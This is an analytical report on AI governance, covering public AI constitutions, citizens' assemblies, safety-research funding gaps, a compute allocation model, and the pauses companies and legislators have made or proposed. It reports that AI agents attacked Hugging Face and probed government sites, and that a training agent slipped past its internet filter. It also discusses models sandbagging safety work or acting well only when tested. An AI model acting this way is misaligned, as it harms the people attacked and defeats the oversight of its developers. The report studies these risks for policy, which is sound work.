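Elo scores are calculated from people's choices between two models. A gap of 22 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues treat this gap as a barely significant advantage for Anthropic's constitution, though their table labels the measure "harmfulness", in which case a higher score would be worse. Anthropic reports no significant difference.

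The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers asked both models questions that didn't include enough information to answer, and checked whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". The principle about disabled people may explain part of it. Anthropic's staff could have written that principle but hadn't, which is a fair argument for asking outsiders. The experiment is weaker evidence that the public controlled the model, because the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

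Anthropic later used one clause from the public constitution to train a released model, according to Ovadya and colleagues. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users, among other things, what they hoped to use AI for. Yet Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

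### Who set the question and who had to follow the answer

These trials gave away little power. On the six-level scale of their Democracy Levels framework, Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's AI forums at level 1, where the public only advises. The other ratings below are based on their definitions.

| Trial | Who set the question | Who had to follow the answer | Level |
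|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The organisers chose the subject and the members chose the issues | Nobody | 1 at most |
| Meta's forums, 2022–2024 | Meta | Nobody | 1 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–2024 | OpenAI, with some choice for the teams | Nobody | 1 at most |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Nobody | 1 |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | Nobody | 1 |

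Anthropic could have reached level 2 by publishing its criteria for editing and rejecting principles before it saw them, and level 3 by promising to use the result. Meta has made such a promise to its Oversight Board, whose decisions on whether individual posts stay up are binding. Ovadya and colleagues put these decisions at level 4 because they are part of a regular process. The board's advice on broader policy is not binding, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The framework separately assesses whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether outsiders trust the process.

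The company trials also covered a narrow part of AI development. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify decisions throughout the process where the public could have a say, starting with whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Later decisions include what data to collect, who labels it and what the training should reward. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly asked how a finished product should treat its users, and the answers they received were inputs in Lazar and Pascal's sense, not control.

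### Two larger plans

Landemore's three-stage global consultation starts with interviews by AI models because the interviews could produce a draft within months, while the citizens' assemblies at the end would take years. If AI advances too fast for the later stages, there would at least be a draft. She would break the results down by region so that a Western preference for individual privacy and an African or Indian preference for national control of data both remain visible. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

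No government or company has agreed to impose those penalties, so the plan is at level 1 for now. There is also a risk that it stops after the first stage, because the companies would have a document they could call the voice of humanity and little reason to pay for a slower process that might contradict it.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller scheme with more power over developers. A lottery would choose 100 Americans to serve for two years on a People's AI Constitution Council. After three months of training, they would pick three constitutions from drafts by frontier developers, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, would examine the drafts and could call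 the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

Within federal purchasing this would be roughly level 4, since each new council would make a binding choice on a fixed schedule. Presidents can already use purchasing this way. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The proposal would give that power to a council that no party had selected. The council would have no control over models sold to anyone else, although Frazier expects private buyers to prefer the same standard.

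### Whether anyone would act on the result

Governments sometimes ignore citizens' assemblies, as critics say. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on a French climate convention's proposals "without filter". The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals, but the government dropped or weakened many of them, and the members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland did better by following an assembly with a public vote. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

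An assembly on AI needs a similar connection. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent British assembly on AI. Such an assembly could at least keep asking what happened to its earlier recommendations. A legislature could go further by committing to vote on each recommendation by a set date. Frazier's council avoids the problem because a contract rule would enforce its choice. But a developer could decline the contracts, since the Pentagon's 2025 awards were small compared with what investors have at stake.

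### Framing and summarising

The people who frame a public consultation can strongly influence its results. Anthropic's participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which assumes that there will be a chatbot. Moderators then removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. Removing it was sensible for training a model, but it hid a demand that might have interested a legislature. Huang and colleagues accept that their method did not cover decisions about how a company is run and could distract attention from those decisions.

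The Swiss organisers left more to the members, who chose their own five issues. Even so, none of the 20 proposals dealt directly with AI escaping human control, although 63% of people in the survey were very or extremely worried about it. Frazier's council would have less freedom than the Swiss assembly because it could only select from drafts that others had written. Developers have the staff to write the most polished drafts. Landemore's first stage would be more open, provided the companies agreed to ask who should govern AI as well as how it should behave.

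Her plan is more exposed to distortion by AI. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than any society. If such models condensed hundreds of millions of answers into one text, they might shift it towards their own values without anyone noticing. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they abandoned. Debate would help correct the quirks of a single model, but not biases that the models share.

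Errors in a summary are also hard to detect. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that researchers are much better at evaluating translations than summaries of political debates. He regards many AI-assisted platforms as improved surveys, because participants write brief comments and hardly interact. Chwalisz and colleagues report that organisers describe a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions when a model summarises a group's discussion. They prefer to use AI for translation, or for a first draft that a facilitator checks and the group then revises. The Swiss members worked without AI, which is feasible for 40 people but not for 400 million.

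### Expertise and accountability

Lay people can judge risk if they have good advice, as the Cambridge residents' board did with gene splicing. They need more time than Anthropic's participants had, and probably more than the Swiss did. The three months of training Frazier proposes would be a large improvement, but he would have experts from government and industry compile the materials. A council that learned about AI mainly from developers might never hear the best case against them. It would be safer to let critics prepare part of the course and let members call their own witnesses.

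Voters cannot remove people chosen by lottery, as they can a politician who makes a terrible decision about AI. This is a real loss, but randomly chosen members have no campaign for a super PAC to fund and no seat to protect. This protection from industry influence would be weaker on Frazier's council, where lobbyists would have two years to get to know the 100 members, so the council would need rules on gifts, meetings and later jobs in the industry. For decisions that bind everyone, Ireland's arrangement is better still, because voters decided whether to accept the assembly's recommendations.

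### Questions that suit an assembly

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. By that test, an assembly on how safe a model must be before release would be worthwhile, but one on a chatbot's tone would be a waste of money, because users can change the setting or switch products.

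Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether an institution behaved properly. They are bad at diagnosing technical failures, which takes specialised knowledge, quick work and sometimes secret information. They also cannot manage an emergency, but they can agree beforehand on what officials may do in one.

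The break-ins of 2026 illustrate the division. An assembly could not have worked out in time why OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but it could have decided months earlier how soon a company must warn the victims of its agents. It could also now examine whether OpenAI had a good reason to make Australia wait, but it would need the company's internal records, which only a public authority could compel OpenAI to provide.

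Questions of purpose and fairness also suit assemblies, because they depend more on what people owe each other than on how a model works. For example, economists can estimate how much the Swiss proposal to tax companies whose AI destroys jobs would raise and whom it would hurt, but they have no special authority on whether displaced workers deserve the money. The question of acceptable risk suits assemblies because, as Dahl argued, knowing the probabilities does not give experts better moral judgement. An assembly's answer to that question could still apply after the models that prompted it have been replaced, whereas a verdict on one model might be out of date before the assembly finished writing it.

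## The gap between capability research and safety research

A citizens' assembly can decide how safe a model must be, but a developer can meet that standard only if someone has worked out how. Working that out is the job of safety research, which appears to get a small share of the total effort in AI. Estimates range from about 2% to about 8%, largely because they count different things.

### Counting papers

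The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, tracks research articles across all of AI. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, yet safety made up only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

A 2026 study produced a higher share. It classified the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. An AI model sorted them by title and abstract into safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities. The totals below are estimates from the published shares.

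| | 2019 | 2026, without NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 999 |
| All accepted papers | About 3,000 | About 12,000 |
| Safety share | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| Other papers for each safety paper | About 330 | About 11 |
| Other papers minus safety papers | About 3,000 | About 10,000 |

Between 2019 and 2026, the share of papers that concerned safety rose from about 0.5% to about 8.5%. But the total number of papers quadrupled, so the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers more than tripled. The 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet met, so the full-year gap will be larger.

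Safety research doesn't need as many papers as capability research, since a good way of detecting deception in one model may work on many others. It matters more whether the method is ready before the models that need it. Counting papers doesn't show this, because a paper that solves a safety problem counts the same as one that fails to.

Of the 2,328 safety papers in the classification, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 53 were about monitoring and nine about control, which aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to. OpenAI would have benefited from better control and monitoring in the summer of 2026. These figures leave out much of the work on control, which appears in reports and blog posts rather than at conferences. The table also overstates the gap between safety and capability research, because its "other" papers include work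 on fairness and reliability as well as capability.

The results for companies are even stranger. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 includes Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ETO deliberately uses a very broad definition of safety. Among the conference papers, which the AI model sorted using a narrower definition, OpenAI's researchers contributed to 74 safety papers and Anthropic's to 51. Neither count includes unpublished work, so a developer that published less safety research might be doing more of it.

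### Computing power, money and staff

Computing power is probably the best measure of a frontier developer's priorities, because its research teams all compete for the same chips. Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true share could be higher. One week may also be unrepresentative.

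When safety research receives a small, constant share of a growing budget, the dollar gap between it and other work widens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. If safety research had received 6% of this spending in both periods, its compute budget would have grown from about $70 million to $360 million, and the gap between it and everything else would have grown from about $1.1 billion to $5.2 billion.

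Staff numbers are harder to interpret. OpenAI's working weeks on safety and alignment rose 77%, but no comparable figure has been published for capability work. Headcounts are also becoming a less useful measure as AI agents take on research. Soni reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A small safety team with many agents could get more done than a large team without them.

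Researchers outside the companies rely heavily on one donor. The conference papers credit Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, in 120 cases, and no other philanthropic funder in more than ten. If it changed its priorities, many of these researchers would have to look for other funding.

These figures all measure effort. Measures of results are rarer and have their own problems. Anthropic says that it screens every action its research agents take, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 20,000 blocked actions, but judging whether the screening worked would also require an estimate of how many harmful actions it missed.

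### Why companies may spend too little

When a company pays for safety research, much of the benefit goes to others. If it publishes a reliable test for deception, its rivals can use the test for free. If it makes a catastrophe less likely, most of the people it protects are not its customers and pay it nothing. Economists call something a public good when its supplier can't easily stop others from benefiting and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Markets tend to undersupply such goods. Capability research, by contrast, brings in customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

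Competition makes this worse, even between companies that want more safety. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each considering a safety programme that would cost $1 billion, including the sales lost by using chips for safety work instead of improving products. Each programme would make an industry-wide disaster less likely, a benefit worth $0.7 billion to each company regardless of which one runs it. The table shows each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

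| | B runs its programme | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| A runs its programme | A +0.4, B +0.4 | A −0.3, B +0.7 |
| A cuts it | A +0.7, B −0.3 | A 0, B 0 |

If B runs its programme, A gains $0.4 billion by running its own and $0.7 billion by cutting it. If B cuts, A loses $0.3 billion by running its programme alone and breaks even by cutting. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both cut, although both would have been better off if neither had. If each programme were also worth $5 billion to the public, the public would lose $10 billion, which neither company took into account.

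In this invented example, each company gains an extra $0.3 billion by cutting its programme, so a penalty larger than that would keep both programmes going. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 300 times too small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds similar reasoning in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. On his reading, the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

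Still, companies do make some sacrifices for safety. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. This duty gives directors legal protection to spend on safety, but it sets no minimum.

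Developers also have a commercial reason to do some safety work, since no business wants an agent that deletes its files. Because there are only a few frontier developers, each can watch what the others do and respond, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round of the example. Underinvestment is probably worst for rare, catastrophic risks, because customers would hardly notice the missing safety work until it was too late.

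### Public money and protective technology

A government can fund research that no company has enough reason to pay for, and can make the results free to everyone. So far the sums have been small. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute every ten hours.

Outside researchers seem willing to do safety research. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the big conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist field. They usually lack access to the best models and enough chips to experiment on them. Public money can buy chips, but only a developer can provide access to its model, so grants would work better alongside a legal right of access.

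Governments can also try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that the protection comes first. For example, a government could pay for AI tools that find and repair flaws in hospital software before models capable of attacking hospitals become common. It could also fund better detection of new diseases before AI makes them easier to design.

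The approach has an advantage over general calls for more safety research because it doesn't require anyone to solve alignment. Hospital software with fewer flaws is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway agent.

However, it can be difficult to tell protective technology from dangerous technology. A tool that helps owners find and fix security flaws also helps attackers find them. Whether it protects people depends on who gets it first and how they use the head start. Anthropic's early release of its most capable model to vetted partners could help, provided that the partners used that time to repair their systems. The Collingridge dilemma also applies, since a government has to guess which dangers are coming before it can fund the right defences.

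### Spending floors

A spending floor would require every developer to devote a minimum share of its research to safety. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic, which devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third, although it could count some projects as "ethical use" that it now leaves out.

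A floor that bound both companies in the example would solve their problem, because neither could gain by cutting. OpenAI's experience suggests that a voluntary floor would not. In July 2023 the company pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. Because the pledge excluded compute secured later, it would cover a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI expanded. If a developer's compute grew fourfold every year, as Anthropic's spending recently did, 20% of one year's stock would be 5% of the next year's and about 1% of the stock the year after. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received the promised compute.

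Even a compulsory floor could waste money if it rose too quickly. The number of experienced safety researchers is limited, and a team that suddenly received five times as many chips might not have five times as many good experiments to run. Raising the floor in steps, with a review before each one, would reduce this risk.

### Who should give up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers whether the compute needed to meet a floor for safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

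At that split, with total compute doubling every six months, the developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research. Halving capability research's share of compute would therefore slow progress to about 71% of its original speed, and the developer would finish about four months later.

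Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−*S*), so each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the remaining danger. Early knowledge is worth the most because it reduces danger for the longest time. At the starting split of compute between capability and safety research, half of the learning comes from watching models in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

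In Gan's model, some danger accumulates each month that an AI system of a given ability exists, and some comes with each increase in ability. Slowing down prolongs the first kind but gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A regulator chooses the split of compute that makes a catastrophe least likely, within a limit on how much service customers may lose, which is 11.5% in the main case. Gan treats the value of service as the square root of the compute spent on it, so the developer can cut customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% and nearly triple safety's share to 14.8%.

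| Policy when customers give up the compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% on safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% on safety throughout | 58% |
| Same loss of service, with most safety work done early | 51% |

Under the best of these policies, the developer initially devotes more than a third of its compute to safety and is back down to 5% by the halfway point. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

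These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, so the model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting their results. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. He also assumed that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, for instance because such an AI, if still under control, could help to align its successors. When he assumed instead that the danger continues, a similar policy of steady spending on safety left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

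Gan's main result is that who should give up compute depends on whether the chips used for capability research can quickly serve customers once that research ends. If they can, customers should give up the compute, because slowing capability research would hurt them more by making them wait longer for both better models and a large increase in service. If they can't, delay does customers little harm, and capability research should give up some compute as well. The answer changes when customers would get 63.5% of all compute after the research ends.

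Several other assumptions can reverse the answer, including capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64%, capability research is the better source of extra safety compute, whatever happens to the chips later. Gan applies this threshold to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, and calculates that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that the extra compute should come from slowing capability research.

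The accounts are inconclusive. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users took up to 7% of the spending, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If 6% of that was safety research, everything else took at least about 62%, slightly below Gan's turning point. Some of that went to running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Gan acknowledges that the true share could be below 64%, but he states his conclusion more firmly than this uncertainty allows.

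Gan's model takes as given how much service customers should give up, which is a question for voters. When Gan triples the permitted loss to 34.5%, the lowest probability of catastrophe he finds is 34% if the chips can later serve customers. He also assumes that the developer obeys the regulator and that no rivals react. Economists have separately modelled how fast to develop AI.

### Telling safety work from capability work

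A floor for safety research requires somebody to decide what counts as safety research, which is hard even for the best-known method in the field. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted AI to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down exactly. Developers later used the same method to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made ChatGPT possible. The method therefore advanced safety and was also one of the most profitable capability advances ever made.

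Such overlap affects how large a floor should be. In Gan's model, customers lose less from safety work that also advances capability, because it brings better models sooner. A regulator that knew about this effect could require more safety research. Without that knowledge, a fixed policy left the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it needed to be. Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research mattered much less.

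Overlap also makes a quota easy to cheat. A developer might use 6% of its research compute for pure safety work, 30% for work that serves both aims, and the rest for pure capability work. It could report its safety share as 6% or 36%, depending on how it classified the mixed work, and the higher figure would satisfy a one-third floor without any change in how it used its compute. Anthropic now counts evenly mixed work as capability research, but a quota would give it a strong reason to count that work as safety research.

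Companies have relabeled expenses in response to similar rules. China gave large tax cuts to firms whose spending on research and development passed a set threshold. The economist Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 24% of the research spending these firms reported was other expenses relabeled as research. Most of the reported spending was genuine, though, so the Chinese case better supports policing a threshold than abandoning it.

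Developers don't yet keep the records needed for policing. Gan notes that Anthropic's 6% came from best-effort labels on a week's work, and that the company's prospectus describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories track how they allocate compute, which would be a sensible place to begin.

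A law could require every developer to publish the figures regularly, with mixed work in a separate category. A company that relabelled mixed projects as safety would have to explain why the mixed category had shrunk, and independent auditors could check a sample of projects. Regulators could set a minimum for safety work after a year or two of comparable figures. Alternatively, they could require a result, such as catching a certain share of the harmful actions that testers plant in an agent's work, and let the developer decide how much to spend. This would avoid the labelling problem but would work only for dangers that somebody knows how to test for.

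### Having AI do the safety research

The shortage of safety researchers would matter less if AI systems could do much of the work. As a small example, Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his paper and to write the simulations, then checked the output himself.

It is unclear how much of the research that AI already does is about safety. Soni reports that safety took 12% of the compute in research carried out by AI, twice its share of Anthropic's research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as AI-driven research's share of all the company's research compute. If Soni's reading is correct, automation already favours safety somewhat, but on EconoTimes' reading the figure is not evidence about safety.

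AI agents do best at research when a computer can score the result, and researchers can turn some safety problems into that form. In 2023 OpenAI studied how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The weak model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the training had recovered:

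score = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model got 60% of answers right, and the strong model got 84% right when trained on the weak model's labels but would have got 90% with correct labels, the score would be 0.8. An agent could test hundreds of training methods against a score like this without waiting for a person to judge each one. But the weak model is only a stand-in for human supervisors, so an agent might find a method that exploits mistakes specific to that model and fails with people.

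Many safety questions are even harder to score. Choosing which dangers to test for depends on judgement, and models did badly when METR had them design evaluations. If agents are good only at the parts of safety research that computers can score, they could produce many papers while the hardest problems remained unsolved.

Safety work done by AI is also hard to trust. A model with aims its developer did not intend could do the work badly on purpose, for example by ignoring a flaw in its successor. People would have to check the work, and few are qualified to do so. Developers can reduce the amount of checking by giving the model problems to which they already know the answers, or by planting errors to see whether it reports them. But a model that recognises such tests may behave well only while it is being tested.

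Automating research may also fail to narrow the gap. If agents made both capability and safety research ten times faster, new models would arrive ten times as often, so each would receive about as much safety research as before. The people who check that research would have a tenth of the time for each model. For safety to gain from automation, developers would have to give safety research a larger share of the agents than it has now, or wait for the checks to finish before training the next model.

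## Slowing or halting development: who could decide and on what grounds

Waiting for safety checks to finish means delaying the next model, and so far only developers have imposed such delays. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. The companies decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, without any government ordering them to do so.

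### Pauses by a single company

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, a month after it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The pause covered one kind of training and lasted two weeks, although OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

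The September pause was broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, an agent in training was assigned to search an offline copy of the web. On 20 September it found a gap in the filter that kept it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would not resume it. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break its own defences. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents.

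By IANS's account, OpenAI had a sensible reason to stop training the model. OpenAI had argued that training was safe because the model could not reach the internet and because monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption proved false, the argument failed. But OpenAI had both written the argument and set the condition for restarting, so no outsider had to agree that it was safe to continue.

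Anthropic slowed development without an incident prompting it to. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

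Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, according to the Greek newspaper report *Anthropic* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). However, one day's trading is weak evidence about what a longer delay would cost.

Amodei describes the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time. It had already dropped a similar promise in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

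### Plans to slow the whole industry

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Amodei (2026) therefore proposed in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry slow down together. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

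His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

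The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The companies also agree less than their public replies suggested. Musk endorsed the essay but then said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not restrict the models that developers use internally, which caused the worst incidents of 2026.

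By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles, which Parekh sets out:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
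4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A model that passed a capability threshold could not go further without matching progress in safety and security.

The second principle goes well beyond the Anthropic CEO's position in June, when he wanted government to be able to block or reverse a model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A power over internal training would cover models like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

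The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a plan to control how developers use their computing power. As Gan describes it, developers would have to reserve minimum shares of that power for customers and for safety research done in the open. The plan would also limit which model they could use for research and cap the risk they could create each month. A monthly cap addresses the danger directly, but someone would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe every month, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

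OpenAI would tie the pace of development to the measured ability of AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

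The company suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word, the model assigns a probability, *p*, to the word that actually comes next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI is right to want other tests as well.

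### What a waiting period would do

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a new model can help build its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait would have little effect at first but a large one if progress started to accelerate out of control.

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next, to 60 days, then 30, then 15, and so on. These times add up to less than 240 days, so in theory the developer could build any number of generations in eight months. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, it could happen at most about four times a year, however fast the research became. With Anthropic's 14 days, it could happen about 26 times a year, which would barely restrict the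 pace of development.

The rule also has loopholes. Developers could keep using the older model during the wait. If the rule applied only to a "significantly more capable" model, they could advance in steps small enough to avoid it. A regulator could close the second loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

### What governments could order

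The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a cabinet secretary stop AI in an emergency, but not merely because safety research had fallen behind.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose restrictions without requiring an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Common Dreams describes the ban as also covering the development of superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a separate bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

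The ban's definition of superintelligence could cover too much or too little. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably meet the first two, so if one criterion were enough, the law would ban products that millions of people use. If a model had to meet them all, a developer could legally build an extremely dangerous one that still shut down when told to.

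Existing emergency powers are a poor substitute for a new law. Sanders said in early December that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency, according to AP. But under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration only lets the president use powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and Congress did not write those laws with AI training in mind. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest fit. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, but it exists to secure production, and using it to stop production would invite a lawsuit. A developer would probably cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

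| Who stops development | Trigger | Scope | Who can reverse it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Whatever the company decides | Its own models | The company | Executives, to the board and investors |
| Several companies | A threshold they agree on | Those taking part | Any company that leaves | Each company, to its own investors |
| Cabinet secretary, under the FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | A developer's training, release or internal use of a model | The secretary, or a court | The secretary, to the president and Congress |
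| Cabinet secretary, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | The systems involved | The secretary, or a court | The secretary, to the president and Congress |
| Congress, under the superintelligence ban | The law taking effect | All advanced development in the US | Congress | Members of Congress, to voters |
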